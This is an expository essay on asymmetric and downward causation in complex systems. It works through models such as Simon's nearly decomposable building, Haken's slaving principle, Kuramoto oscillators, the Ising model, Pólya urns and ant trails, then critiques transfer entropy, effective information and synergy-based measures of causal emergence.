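Philosophers who disagree about whether a membrane's voltage *causes* its channels to open can still agree on how fast the channels respond and how much one channel changes the voltage. Asymmetric causality is a claim about facts of this kind, and people who make it tend to run together four different asymmetries:

- *Dependence:* a macro-variable cannot change unless some component changes, but components can change while the macro-variable stays the same.
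- *Speed:* components often adjust to a macro-variable much faster than the macro-variable itself changes.
- *Strength:* one component barely moves the macro-variable, while the macro-variable may act on every component.
- *Traceability:* the state of the whole often explains what a component did, but doesn't reveal which components put the whole in that state.

### Dependence

A macro-variable cannot change unless the system's components change. This is called supervenience, and it holds for every macro-variable by definition. Whether the components can change while the macro-variable stays the same depends on which macro-variable one picks and on its current value.

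Suppose the components are 100 coins and the macro-variable is the number of heads. About $10^{29}$ arrangements give 50 heads, so many changes to the coins leave that count the same. Only one arrangement gives 100 heads, so any change to it changes the count. If the macro-variable is instead whether the number of heads is even, turning over any single coin changes it, whatever the arrangement.

This asymmetry is compatible with any amount of downward influence. The average age of the passengers in a lift depends on the passengers, just as a flock's velocity depends on its birds, but the average does not affect the passengers. The voltage across a nerve membrane depends on the ions in the same way, and it strongly affects the membrane's ion channels.

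### Speed

Differences in speed can arise even when the links between components are the same in both directions. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the example of a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

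A building with two rooms of two cubicles each is enough to show why. Suppose a cubicle's temperature changes by 1 degree per hour for each degree of difference from the other cubicle in its room, and by 0.01 degrees per hour for each degree of difference from the cubicle behind the thick wall. One room starts with cubicles at 24 and 16 degrees, and the other with cubicles at 14 and 10. After three hours, the cubicles in the warmer room differ by only 0.02 degrees, while the rooms still differ by 7.5. It takes about a week for the difference between the rooms to fall to 0.3 degrees. If $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the average temperatures of the rooms, then

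$$\frac{d\bar A}{dt} = 0.01\,(\bar B - \bar A),$$

so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the rooms will exchange heat.

Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, but in the long run it depends on them only through aggregates, such as their average temperatures. The average temperature of a room is therefore almost fixed for a cubicle inside it, which reaches that temperature within a few hours and then follows it for days.

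Simon admits that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thinks that many natural ones are. Atomic nuclei vibrate faster than the electrons around them, which vibrate faster than whole molecules. In an organisation, people deal mostly with colleagues in their own department, and he believes that senior executives plan further ahead than junior ones. He says the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices, but consumer spending is an exception, with strong links to most industries.

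He then weakens his own evidence by remarking that any important complex systems that lack this structure may escape our observation and understanding. Nearly decomposable systems may therefore seem common partly because scientists can study them. The ring of nodes that average with their neighbours is a simple example of a system without rooms. Its slowest wave of differences fades only about four times as slowly as the next slowest, which fades only about twice as slowly as the one after it, so there is no clear gap between fast and slow.

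The 2013 essay *Simon on complexity* points out that the influences of different subsystems are harder to separate when effects are not proportional to causes. Simon's building is an easy case because heat flow is proportional to the difference in temperature.

The physicist Hermann Haken developed a method for harder cases as part of *synergetics*, his theory of how order forms in systems with many parts. His example in *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?* (2017) is an audience clapping after a concert. At first people clap irregularly, then a few begin to clap in rhythm, and soon the whole audience joins in. Haken calls the common rhythm an *order parameter*, a macro-variable that describes the collective state and determines what the individuals do. His *slaving principle* is that near a point where the old state becomes unstable, a few slow order parameters determine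 the values of all the fast variables.

Two equations are enough to see how this works:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \varepsilon x - xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -g y + x^2,$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $g = 10$. While $x$ and $y$ are small, $x$ grows by about 10% per unit of time. By contrast, $y$ approaches its target of $x^2/g$ so quickly that the gap shrinks by nearly two thirds in a tenth of a unit. Since $x$ hardly changes in that time, one can treat $y$ as if it had already reached the target:

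$$y \approx \frac{x^2}{g}, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} \approx \varepsilon x - \frac{x^3}{g}.$$

This leaves one equation for $x$. Growth stops when $x^2 = \varepsilon g = 1$, so $x$ settles at 1 (if it started above zero) and $y$ at 0.1. $x$ takes about 23 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.7. After the first moments, the approximation for $y$ is off by at most about 2%.

*Thermodynamically Induced Particle Transport* (2021) uses a pair of equations of almost the same form, except that the slow variable decays instead of growing. It eliminates the fast variable by the same method, an approximation justified by the small ratio of the two relaxation times.

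The variable $y$ is the only thing that stops $x$ from growing, although the name "slaving" suggests that it has no influence on $x$. If an experimenter clamped $y$ at 0, $x$ would grow without limit, and if they clamped it at 0.2, $x$ would shrink towards zero. But if they doubled $y$ to 0.2 and then let go, $y$ would recover so quickly that $x$ would drop by only about 1%. The fast variable therefore has a large effect on the slow one only when its change lasts.

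Haken calls this mutual dependence *circular causality* because each member of the audience hears the collective clapping and helps to produce it. Many sociologists have criticised his word "enslavement" because people are free to decide. Haken accepts that enslavement comes in degrees, since an audience member can stop clapping at any time, whereas the value of $y$ is fully determined.

The approximation fails if the two speeds are too similar. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds $g/8$, which is 1.25 here, $x$ overshoots its final value and oscillates around it, whereas the single equation for $x$ predicts a smooth approach. *The Role of Synergetics in Science* accordingly restricts the slaving principle to systems "close to instability". In the example, the state $x = 0$ becomes unstable as $\varepsilon$ passes zero, so $x$ is slow whenever $\varepsilon$ is close to zero. *Nonlocal Quantum Phase Transitions*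 (2026) describes a similar case in which one variable's rate falls to zero near the critical point, while the other variable stays fast and follows the first.

Eliminating the fast variable also discards some of the randomness. *How Fluctuations Control Chiral Symmetry Breaking in Reacting Mixtures of Chiral Molecules* (2026) applies this method to a chemical mixture whose slow variable is the imbalance between left-handed and right-handed molecules. The simplified equation leaves out fluctuations that affect the fast and slow variables together.

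Under the slaving principle, the slow variable can belong to a component instead of the whole. For example, a pension fund may revise its holdings once a quarter, while a share price, which is a macro-variable of the market the fund trades in, can change many times a second.

### Strength

The *Kuramoto model*, which the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced in 1975, allows an exact comparison of upward and downward strength. It describes $N$ oscillators, such as flashing fireflies or clapping hands, that each repeat a cycle. The phase $\theta_i$ is oscillator $i$'s position in its cycle, written as an angle, and $\omega_i$ is the speed at which it would run alone. Each oscillator is drawn towards the phases of all the others with a strength $K$:

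$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \frac{K}{N}\sum_j \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i).$$

Now picture each oscillator as a point on a circle of radius 1 and take the average position of all the points. Let $r$ be the distance of this average from the centre and $\psi$ its direction. If the oscillators are spread evenly around the circle, $r$ is 0, and if they all have the same phase, it is 1. The sum then simplifies exactly:

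$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + K r \sin(\psi - \theta_i).$$

With 1,000 oscillators, moving one to the opposite side of the circle moves its point by 2 and the average by 2/1,000, so one oscillator can change $r$ by at most 0.002. The collective term, however, enters every oscillator's equation in full. If $K = 2$ and $r = 0.8$, it can speed up or slow down any oscillator by as much as 1.6 radians per unit of time, while any single other oscillator contributes at most 0.002.

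But this compares one oscillator with a thousand, since the collective term is the sum of a thousand small contributions. If all the oscillators move, $r$ can go from 1 to 0. The asymmetry also shrinks in small groups, because one of two oscillators can move the average by as much as 1. It can disappear in a large group if one member has much more weight than the others.

The collective term also does not always override an oscillator's own speed. Suppose the synchronised oscillators all run at speed $\Omega$. Another oscillator can keep pace with them only if its own speed differs from $\Omega$ by no more than $Kr$ (1.6 in the example). An oscillator outside that range speeds up and slows down as the group passes it, but never joins.

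*The Mechanics of Emergence* uses this model to illustrate local blindness, on the grounds that no oscillator knows the aggregate phase. It is an odd choice, because the rest of the system affects an oscillator only through the aggregate phase $\psi$ and the degree of order $r$. The strength of the pull at a single moment is not enough to determine both values, but the oscillator still responds to the system as a whole.

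### Critical points

Even with equal components in a large system, one component can have a large effect if the system is near a critical point.

The Ising model is a simple version of the magnet that Machta and colleagues studied. Each spin is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). It tends to align with its four nearest neighbours, while heat makes it flip at random. The macro-variable is the magnetisation $m$, the average of all the spins. On a 100 by 100 grid, flipping one spin immediately changes $m$ by 0.0002.

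The later effect depends on the temperature. Suppose an experimenter holds one spin up permanently and lets the others settle. This shifts the expected value of every other spin by that spin's correlation with the held one. If there is no outside field and the edges of the grid join up, so that all sites are equivalent, the expected magnetisation becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid \text{one spin held up}] = \mathbb{E}[m^2],$$

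where the right-hand side is the average of $m^2$ when no spin is held. At a very high temperature, the spins are independent and this is 0.0001, which is just the held spin's own share of the average. At the critical temperature, about 2.269 in the usual units, it is roughly 0.35. One spin in ten thousand then moves the average about 3,500 times as much as its own share.

This strong influence also spreads slowly, from neighbour to neighbour. At the critical temperature, the time the grid needs to settle grows slightly faster than the square of its width. Well below that temperature, the formula gives an even larger effect, but a large grid that already points down would take practically forever to turn over.

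In Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld's 1987 sandpile model, upward influence is strong and fast. Each site on a grid holds some grains. A site with four or more grains topples, sending one to each of its four neighbours, and grains that cross the edge of the grid are lost. The experimenter adds one grain at a random site, waits until the toppling stops, then adds another.

On a 3-by-3 grid with one grain on every site, an extra grain in the middle causes no toppling. If every site holds three grains, the same extra grain causes ten topplings, two at the middle site and one at each of the others. The added grain and the rule are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how close the other sites were to toppling.

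Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld found that the pile reaches a critical state by itself, without anyone having to tune a temperature. One grain can then start an avalanche of any size that the grid allows, though large avalanches are rarer than small ones. In the long run, each added grain has to push one grain over the edge on average. On a grid of 100 by 100, this takes about 350 topplings per added grain, yet around 55% of the added grains cause none at all. (Real sand mostly doesn't behave like this, although experimenters have found similar avalanches in piles of long-grained rice.)

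The sandpile also illustrates the objection that near-decomposability does not easily account for effects out of proportion to their causes. Most grains affect only nearby sites, so the pile seems to consist of nearly separate regions until one grain sets off an avalanche that crosses all of them.

### Gradual or abrupt?

These models only partly support Peterlein's claim that upward influence is gradual and downward influence is abrupt. Upward influence is gradual if the macro-variable is an average over many components that affect one another only weakly. In the sandpile, upward influence can be abrupt, and in the Ising model at its critical temperature, it is strong but slow.

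The downward half of the claim fits the models no better. In the worked example of slaving, $y$ adjusts quickly but moves smoothly because it follows a slow variable. A Kuramoto oscillator also speeds up or slows down smoothly. *The Mechanics of Emergence* gives the example that when the economy crashes, "each worker is laid off". At the worst of the Great Depression, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, so most kept their jobs.

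How abruptly a component responds depends largely on whether it has a threshold, and how abruptly a macro-variable responds depends on how many components are near theirs. Neither depends on whether the influence runs up or down. Losing a job is abrupt because people usually either have a particular job or don't, and a quarrel with one manager can end it as suddenly as a recession can. Similarly, an Ising spin can only jump between up and down, whether or not the rest of the grid has changed.

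Peterlein also cites the Kuramoto model for the idea that oscillators "snap into synchronization" once the coupling $K$ passes a critical value. In the standard textbook case, where most natural speeds lie near the middle of a bell-shaped curve, the order instead grows continuously:

$$r = \sqrt{1 - K_c/K},$$

where $K_c$ is the critical coupling. This gives $r = 0.1$ when $K$ is 1% above the critical value and 0.71 when it is twice that value. If the natural speeds are spread evenly over a range, $r$ does jump, from 0 to about 0.79. In both cases, though, it is the experimenter who changes $K$, so even a real jump would not be an example of the whole acting abruptly on its parts.

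### Traceability

The Pólya urn is the standard example of a process whose early steps matter most. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reports that the share of red balls always settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

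The expected final share is always equal to the present share. If $R$ of the $n$ balls are red, the expected share after the next draw is

$$\frac{R}{n}\cdot\frac{R+1}{n+1} + \frac{n-R}{n}\cdot\frac{R}{n+1} = \frac{R}{n}.$$

This property makes the share a *martingale*, and *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) uses it to show that the share converges. The first draw therefore moves the expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3. The urn holds 101 balls before the hundredth draw, so that draw moves the expected final share by less than 0.01.

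The final share carries as much information about the hundredth draw as about the first, roughly 0.28 bits. Pemantle explains that the probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many of each colour it contains, not on their order. For example, red-red-blue has probability $1/2 \times 2/3 \times 1/4 = 1/12$, and blue-red-red has probability $1/2 \times 1/3 \times 2/4 = 1/12$. If the final share of red is 70%, the first and hundredth draws were each red with probability 0.7.

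An intervention does distinguish them. Here is the expected final share of red after someone either sees a red draw or forces one by picking out a red ball:

| | First draw | Hundredth draw |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees that it is red | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Someone forces it to be red | 0.667 | 0.505 |

Seeing a red ball on the hundredth draw is evidence that the urn was already mostly red, whereas forcing a red draw only adds a red ball. Even a complete record of the draws from many urns could not show that early draws influence later ones, because the same records would result from tossing coins whose biases someone had picked at random beforehand, with every bias equally likely. An observer would have to intervene or look inside the urn to tell the two processes apart.

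The first draw has a large effect only when the urn is nearly empty. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, the first draw moves the expected final share only from 0.5 to 0.505. The effect also depends on the rule for adding balls. In Friedman's urn, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour, and Pemantle reports that the share then always converges to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. The first draw therefore has no effect on the final share. But convergence can be very slow. With those numbers, about 97% of the lead from the first draw remains, on average, after a million draws.

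*Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* mentions that Arthur and colleagues used both kinds of urn in the 1980s to model how industries cluster and how firms divide a market. Whether an early customer has a lasting effect on market shares would depend on which kind of urn the market resembles.

### Ants on a bridge

Peterlein's example of untraceable influence is a colony of ants that settles on one path. Deneubourg, Aron, Goss and their colleagues studied this in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant* (1990), using a bridge that splits into two branches and rejoins. Each ant leaves a trail of pheromone, a chemical that attracts other ants. At first, about equal numbers took each branch, but the colony eventually settled on one.

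The team's model gives the probability that an ant takes the left branch as

$$P_L = \frac{(h+L)^a}{(h+L)^a + (h+R)^a},$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches and $h$ sets how much pheromone it takes to affect an ant's choice. If $a = 1$ and each ant adds one unit, this is exactly a Pólya urn that starts with $h$ balls of each colour. The traffic would then settle at a random split instead of choosing a branch.

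An exponent of about 2 fits the experiment better. With $a = 2$ and $h = 20$, the first ant to go left raises the next ant's probability of going left only from 50% to 52%. But once 100 ants have gone left and 50 right, the probability is 75%. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) explains that when reinforcement is this strong, all but a finite number of draws are of the same colour. In the model, every ant therefore eventually takes the same branch, if the pheromone doesn't evaporate.

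Downward influence, from trail to ant, is easier to trace here than upward influence, from ants to trail. If the left branch has 100 units of pheromone and the right has none, an ant goes left with probability 97%, so the trail explains its choice very well. But the trail doesn't show which of the hundred ants was decisive in forming it.

An observer may still be able to trace the outcome to a condition, even if not to a single ant. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (1989), Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and their colleagues offered colonies a short branch and a long one, and the colonies usually chose the short one. Ants that take the short branch return sooner, so pheromone builds up there faster. But when the short branch opened only after a trail had formed on the long one, the colony usually stayed on the long branch.

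Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that colonies of another species, *Lasius niger*, also consistently select the shorter path. They compared models with their data and concluded that ants turning back on the way contributed much more to this selection than ants laying trail in both directions. Garnier, Guérécheau and colleagues report in *Path selection and foraging efficiency in Argentine ant transport networks* that ants at a fork prefer the branch that deviates least from their current direction.

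The colony's choice doesn't reveal the rule individual ants follow, either. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, point out that researchers had fitted the model with an exponent of 2 to the behaviour of whole colonies, and that many different individual rules could produce the same colony behaviour. They therefore filmed ants in an empty arena and estimated the pheromone at each point from how many ants had walked there.

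In about 600,000 measurements, an ant's average turning angle was proportional to

$$\frac{L-R}{L+R},$$

the difference in pheromone between its left and right sides divided by the total. So individual ants respond in proportion to the contrast between the two sides, not out of proportion to it as the earlier model had suggested. In a simulation of ants that follow this rule on a bridge, about 70% ended up on one branch. Perna and colleagues explain the apparent conflict by the randomness in the ants' movement. An ant that turns only slightly towards the stronger trail can still be quite likely to arrive on that side of the fork, because the small bias adds up over many steps.

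*The Fractal Architecture of Emergence* claims that the inability to attribute a path to a particular ant is "not a measurement limitation" but a fact of information theory. This is true only for an observer who sees only the finished trail. An observer with a complete record of the draws from an urn, and the urn's rule, can calculate how much each draw changed the expected final share. These changes add up exactly to the difference between the final share and one half. The physicists who ranked starlings by when they turned did something similar.

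## Measuring causal strength at different levels

The equations of the Kuramoto model specify how strongly each oscillator influences the others, but researchers who study a real flock or brain usually have only recordings. They have proposed several measures of causal strength, expressed in bits and calculated from recordings or experimental results. These measures quantify different things and can give completely different results for the same system.

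### Transfer entropy

Peterlein proposes transfer entropy as the measure of asymmetric causality. The physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced it in 2000 because mutual information has no direction. To find the transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$, take the uncertainty about $Y$'s next state for someone who knows $Y$'s past, and subtract the uncertainty for someone who knows $X$'s past too:

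$$T_{X\to Y} = H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\text{past}}) - H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\text{past}}, X_{\text{past}}).$$

Suppose one lamp switches on or off at random every second, and a second lamp copies the first lamp's previous state, with an error one time in ten. The transfer entropy is 0.53 bits from the first lamp to the second and zero in the other direction.

Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a line of 100 chaotic maps. Each map is a rule that computes a number from its own last value and that of its neighbour on one side, so influence can run only one way. Transfer entropy in the opposite direction was zero at every coupling strength. At one strength, the line settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbouring maps then shared one bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy was correctly zero because no new information was passing between them.

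He also applied it to a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea and found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse. But he pointed out that both could have been responding to a common external trigger.

Walker, Cisneros and Davies (2012), in *Evolutionary Transitions and Top-Down Causation*, used transfer entropy to compare levels. They simulated 1,000 populations, each of which would fluctuate chaotically if left alone. In generation $n+1$, the size of population $i$ is

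$$x_{i,n+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,f_i(x_{i,n}) + \varepsilon\, m_n,$$

where $f_i$ is the population's own growth rule, $m_n$ is the average of what all the growth rules produce, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much the average counts. They ran the model for 10,000 generations and measured the transfer entropy between the average population size and one population picked at random.

With $\varepsilon = 0.075$, the upward and downward values were nearly equal. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the average began to cycle through four phases and the downward value was slightly larger, even though each population still depended mostly on its own growth. The downward value was also larger at higher $\varepsilon$, except where all the populations became identical. Walker and colleagues concluded that collective states arise when information flows mainly from the whole to the parts. They suggested that the origins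 of life and of multicellular organisms involved a reversal from upward to downward flow.

The simulation gives only weak support to such a large claim. The average appears in every population's equation, so the downward influence was built in. However, Walker and colleagues cite other studies in which maps coupled only to their neighbours behaved similarly. The measure also fails where the collective is strongest. When all the populations are identical, the average adds no information beyond each population's own past, so the transfer entropy is zero in both directions.

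The comparison is also between one population and a thousand, which favours the downward direction. Suppose each bird's next heading, measured from north, is 0.9 times the flock's present average heading plus a random error of its own. The next average is then 0.9 times the present one, plus the average error. Someone who knows the present average can't predict the next one any better by also learning one bird's heading, so the transfer entropy from a bird to the flock is exactly zero. From the flock to a bird it is above zero, because a bird's own past is only a rough guide to the average that helps set its next heading. Yet if an experimenter turned all the birds by ten degrees, the next average would shift by nine, so the birds do influence the flock. The transfer entropy from a bird to the flock is zero only because the present average already includes each bird's contribution.

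In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) found a more general problem that arises when variables act jointly. Their examples use the *exclusive-or* of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Let $X$ be a sequence of random bits, and let each new bit of $Y$ be the exclusive-or of the last bits of $X$ and $Y$. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is one bit, but neither $X$'s past alone nor $Y$'s past alone helps predict $Y$. The information comes from the two pasts together, and transfer entropy counts all of it as coming from $X$.

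This might not bother an experimenter, since flipping a bit of $X$ does flip the next bit of $Y$. The second example is a worse problem for measuring causes. Let $X$ and $Y$ be random, and let each bit of $Z$ be the exclusive-or of the previous bits of $X$ and $Y$. Flipping a bit of either $X$ or $Y$ always flips the next bit of $Z$, but the transfer entropy from each to $Z$ is zero.

One can try to repair this by assuming that the observer also knows the other sequence. The measure then gives one bit from $X$ and one bit from $Y$, for a total of two bits of influence on a variable with only one bit of uncertainty.

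James and colleagues explain the trouble with *partial information decomposition*, which splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either source provides. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information unique to each source, and $S$ is synergistic information, available only from both sources together. Transfer entropy adds unique and synergistic information without distinguishing them, and there is no generally accepted formula for the unique part alone. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017), which calculates transfer entropy between neighbouring scales of a spiral wave, therefore uses a second measure as a check. If the two agree, synergy is not affecting the result.

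Even without synergy, one variable can influence another without improving on predictions made from the other's own past. For example, if two lamps copy each other every second, starting with one on and one off, each alternates between on and off. Each lamp's own past then predicts its future perfectly, so the transfer entropy is zero in both directions. But if someone switches one lamp by hand, the other takes on its new state a second later.

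Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, found the same thing in the cellular automaton rule 54, where gliders cross a regular background. They compared transfer entropy with *information flow*, a measure based on the effects of intervening to set a cell's state. Transfer entropy from each cell to its right-hand neighbour averaged 0.08 bits, while information flow averaged 0.52 bits. Transfer entropy was almost zero in the background because the cells' states repeat, although changing one cell there would have changed its neighbours. It was high along the gliders, where a cell's own past predicts its next state poorly and its neighbour's state adds information.

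Transfer entropy is a good guide to where an observer should look for useful predictions, but it does not measure how strongly a flock affects a bird or a bird affects a flock. Peterlein's claim that it captures asymmetric causality is wrong unless "causality" just means prediction.

### Effective information

In 2013, the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed comparing levels by intervention. One sets a system to each of its $n$ possible states equally often and sees what it does next. *Effective information* is the mutual information between the state one sets and the state that follows:

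$$EI = H(\text{next state}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(\text{next state}\mid do(s_i)),$$

where $do(s_i)$ means setting the system to state $s_i$. A light switch that controls a bulb scores 1 bit. A dial with 256 settings, each of which gives a different brightness, scores 8.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a chain with four states to show that a coarser description can score higher. From any of the first three states, the chain moves to one of those three at random. From the fourth, it stays where it is. If one sets all four states equally often, all four are equally likely to come next, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Knowing which state one set leaves $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty in three cases out of four and none in the other, or 1.19 bits on average. The effective information is therefore

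$$2 - 1.19 = 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

Merging the first three states into one gives a two-state chain in which each state is always followed by itself, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls a gain of this kind *causal emergence*.

The gain is possible because effective information is the product of the system's size, $\log_2 n$ for $n$ states, and its *effectiveness*. Effectiveness is 1 if every state leads to its own unique successor, and lower if there is randomness or if several states lead to the same one. Merging reduces the chain's size from 2 to 1 but raises its effectiveness from 0.41 to 1.

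A merged version of a system can score higher than the detailed one even without randomness. Hoel also describes a network of six logic gates whose behaviour is completely determined. The network scores only 2.43 bits because many of its states lead to the same next state, while a merged version scores 3 bits.

### Where the extra 0.19 bits come from

An experimenter who sets the four states equally often picks the fourth state a quarter of the time. After the merger, she picks it half the time. Let $q$ be the proportion of trials in which she picks it, and suppose that she divides the rest equally among the other three. The mutual information is then

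$$-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

for the original chain and for the merged one alike. It is 0.81 bits if $q$ is a quarter and 1 bit if $q$ is a half. All of the gain comes from changing $q$.

By the data-processing inequality, merging states in any system cannot increase the mutual information if the interventions stay the same. A macro-level can have higher mutual information only because weighting the merged states equally means weighting the original states unequally.

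Merging states doesn't give the experimenter a new way to intervene either. Hoel defines setting a merged state as an average over settings of its members, so setting the chain to the group means setting it to each of the three states in a third of the trials. In this sense, merging averages over existing causes without adding any.

Hoel is open about the role of the weights. He compares a system to a noisy communication channel, which transmits more information under some ways of choosing the inputs than others. On this view, a macro-level is a code that corrects errors. Suppose someone sends a 12-bit message through the four-state chain. Treating each state as a separate symbol takes six steps, but many symbols arrive garbled. Treating the first three states as one symbol takes 12 steps, and every symbol arrives intact.

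The comparison explains well why a coarse description can be the best one for controlling a system, but less clearly why a good code should count as an additional cause. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that the theory supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what we can know and explain. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) adds that there is no empirical reason to prefer equal weights, and that researchers rarely know both a system's micro-level rules and the right way to merge its states.

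*Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, also criticises the theory. Hoel sent him a five-page response, but Aaronson said he stood by what he had written. The exchange led Hoel to write *a primer on causal emergence* in The Intrinsic Perspective, where he attributes the criticism to a misunderstanding.

Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee object, in *Causal Emergence* (2022), that the theory's macro-level interventions are ambiguous. A small change to the chain shows how this can happen. If the third state has a 10% chance of moving to the fourth and otherwise moves at random among the first three as before, merging the three still raises the effective information, from 0.73 to 0.89 bits. But now, as with total cholesterol, the effect of setting the chain to the group depends on which member state one chooses, because the chance of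 reaching the fourth state is 10% from the third state and zero from the other two.

They also object that merging states and leaving out variables can give different results depending on the order. Suppose a chain moves from $a$ to $b$, then to $c$, where it stays. If we first merge $a$ and $b$, starting the chain in each equally often, the merged state has a 50% chance of lasting one step, and so apparently a 25% chance of lasting two. But if we first run the original chain for two steps and leave out the moment in between, it always ends at $c$, so the merged state has no chance of lasting two steps.

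Hoel has answered the objection about weights in several ways. He compares equal weights to a randomised trial, in which the experimenter assigns treatments without regard to what usually happens. In a later paper, he argues that if the weights had to match across levels, we would have to judge a light switch by counting the atoms in it. He also suggests that nature may favour some inputs over others, in which case a system could be naturally suited to a macro-level description.

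The analogy with a trial is reasonable as a rule for designing experiments, but it doesn't make the extra 0.19 bits a property of the chain, which is the same in both experiments. The appeal to nature implies that the right weights depend on a system's surroundings, so researchers would have to measure them.

A different worry is that the fundamental laws of physics may be deterministic and never lead two states to the same successor. The micro-level would then have an effectiveness of 1, and no macro-level could have a higher one. Hoel considers it an open question whether physics is like this. Even if it is, causal emergence could still help researchers choose a scale when noise affects the smallest things they can measure.

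### Dividing the credit among levels

Hoel has since revised the theory, first in the preprint *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025). As Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, explains, the new version starts from two properties of a cause. Its *sufficiency* is the probability that the effect follows if the cause occurs. Its *necessity* is the probability that the effect does not follow if some other cause occurs instead. Both have more general versions based on entropy, and for a system with $n$ states and equal weights these combine into

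$$CP = \frac{EI}{\log_2 n},$$

which is the effectiveness from the first theory. The size of the system no longer counts.

The revised theory also looks at the levels in between. In the four-state chain, one can merge two of the three random states and then add the third. The score is 0.41 for the original chain, 0.58 after the first merger and 1 after the second, so the mergers add 0.17 and 0.42. Hoel uses the entropy of these two gains to measure how evenly they are spread, and calls the result *emergent complexity*. Here it is 0.87 bits, out of a possible 1 bit for two steps.

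In the first theory, the level with the highest score seemed to deprive the others of causal power, which reversed the exclusion argument. In the revised theory, every level can contribute a share. The revised theory also discards mergers that misrepresent the dynamics below them, which should exclude mergers like that of $a$ and $b$.

To answer the objection about weights, Hoel uses a system of eight states in two groups of four, where each state moves at random within its own group. Equal weights for the eight states give equal weights for the two groups, so the interventions match across levels. Effective information is 1 bit at both levels, so it shows no emergence. In the revised theory, the score rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the groups.

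This answers the objection but raises another, because the gain now comes entirely from dividing the same 1 bit by 3 in one case and by 1 in the other. Sufficiency rises for a similar reason. The forecast "it will rain this week" is more likely to come true than "it will rain at ten past three on Tuesday", because it claims less. The revised score is therefore useful for measuring what proportion of a description's distinctions matter for what happens next, but a higher proportion does not mean a larger effect.

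*Consilience in Causation* reports causal emergence under more than a dozen measures of causation and finds that effective information is the most conservative of them. The result therefore doesn't depend on one formula, but the measures are not independent evidence for it, because they all combine sufficiency and necessity in some way.

Checking every possible grouping of states is often impractical. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and 20 states in more than 50 trillion. Hoel therefore adapts a method by Zhang and colleagues that estimates the available gain from the table of transition probabilities, without searching through the groupings.

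The level with the most effective information can be an intermediate one. *A Law of Emergence* (Chen, 2025) calculates effective information for square blocks of spins in a 64-by-64 Ising model just below the critical temperature. Single spins score 0.03 bits, blocks 16 spins wide score 1.46, and blocks 32 spins wide score 1.08. According to Chen, averaging removes noise, but a very large block cannot respond as a unit within one time step.

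The idea is plausible, but calling it a law is premature. The derivation in the main text shows that a lower bound on effective information has a peak, which doesn't prove that effective information itself has one. A single spin has only two values, so it can't score more than 1 bit, while a block of 256 spins has 257 possible averages and therefore a higher maximum score. In Chen's other test, a simulation of agents that leave trails, the best block size scores 0.86 bits and a much smaller one scores 0.76, each with a standard error of 0.05, so the difference is little evidence of a peak.

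These scores compare the influence of macro-states on later macro-states with the influence of micro-states on later micro-states. They don't measure how strongly a whole affects its parts. Hoel himself complains that people confuse causal emergence with top-down causation.

### When two bits act together

Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues proposed a test for downward causation itself in *Reconciling emergences* (2020). They treat synergy, which causes trouble for transfer entropy, as the mark of emergence. On their definition, a macro-variable exerts downward causation if it carries information about a component's future that no component carries by itself. Since nobody agrees on how to calculate unique information, they also give a criterion that needs only ordinary mutual information:

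$$\Delta_j = I(V_t; X^j_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(X^i_t; X^j_{t+1}).$$

The first term is the information the macro-variable $V$ provides about the next state of component $j$. The sum adds up the information each component provides about that state on its own. If $\Delta_j$ is above zero for any component, the macro-variable passes the test.

Take a system of two random bits. At each step, the first becomes the exclusive-or of the two, and the second takes a new random value. Let $V$ be the exclusive-or of the present bits, so that it is 1 if they differ. $V$ determines the next state of the first bit, which gives 1 bit of information. The first bit alone reveals nothing about it, and neither does the second, so

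$$\Delta_1 = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

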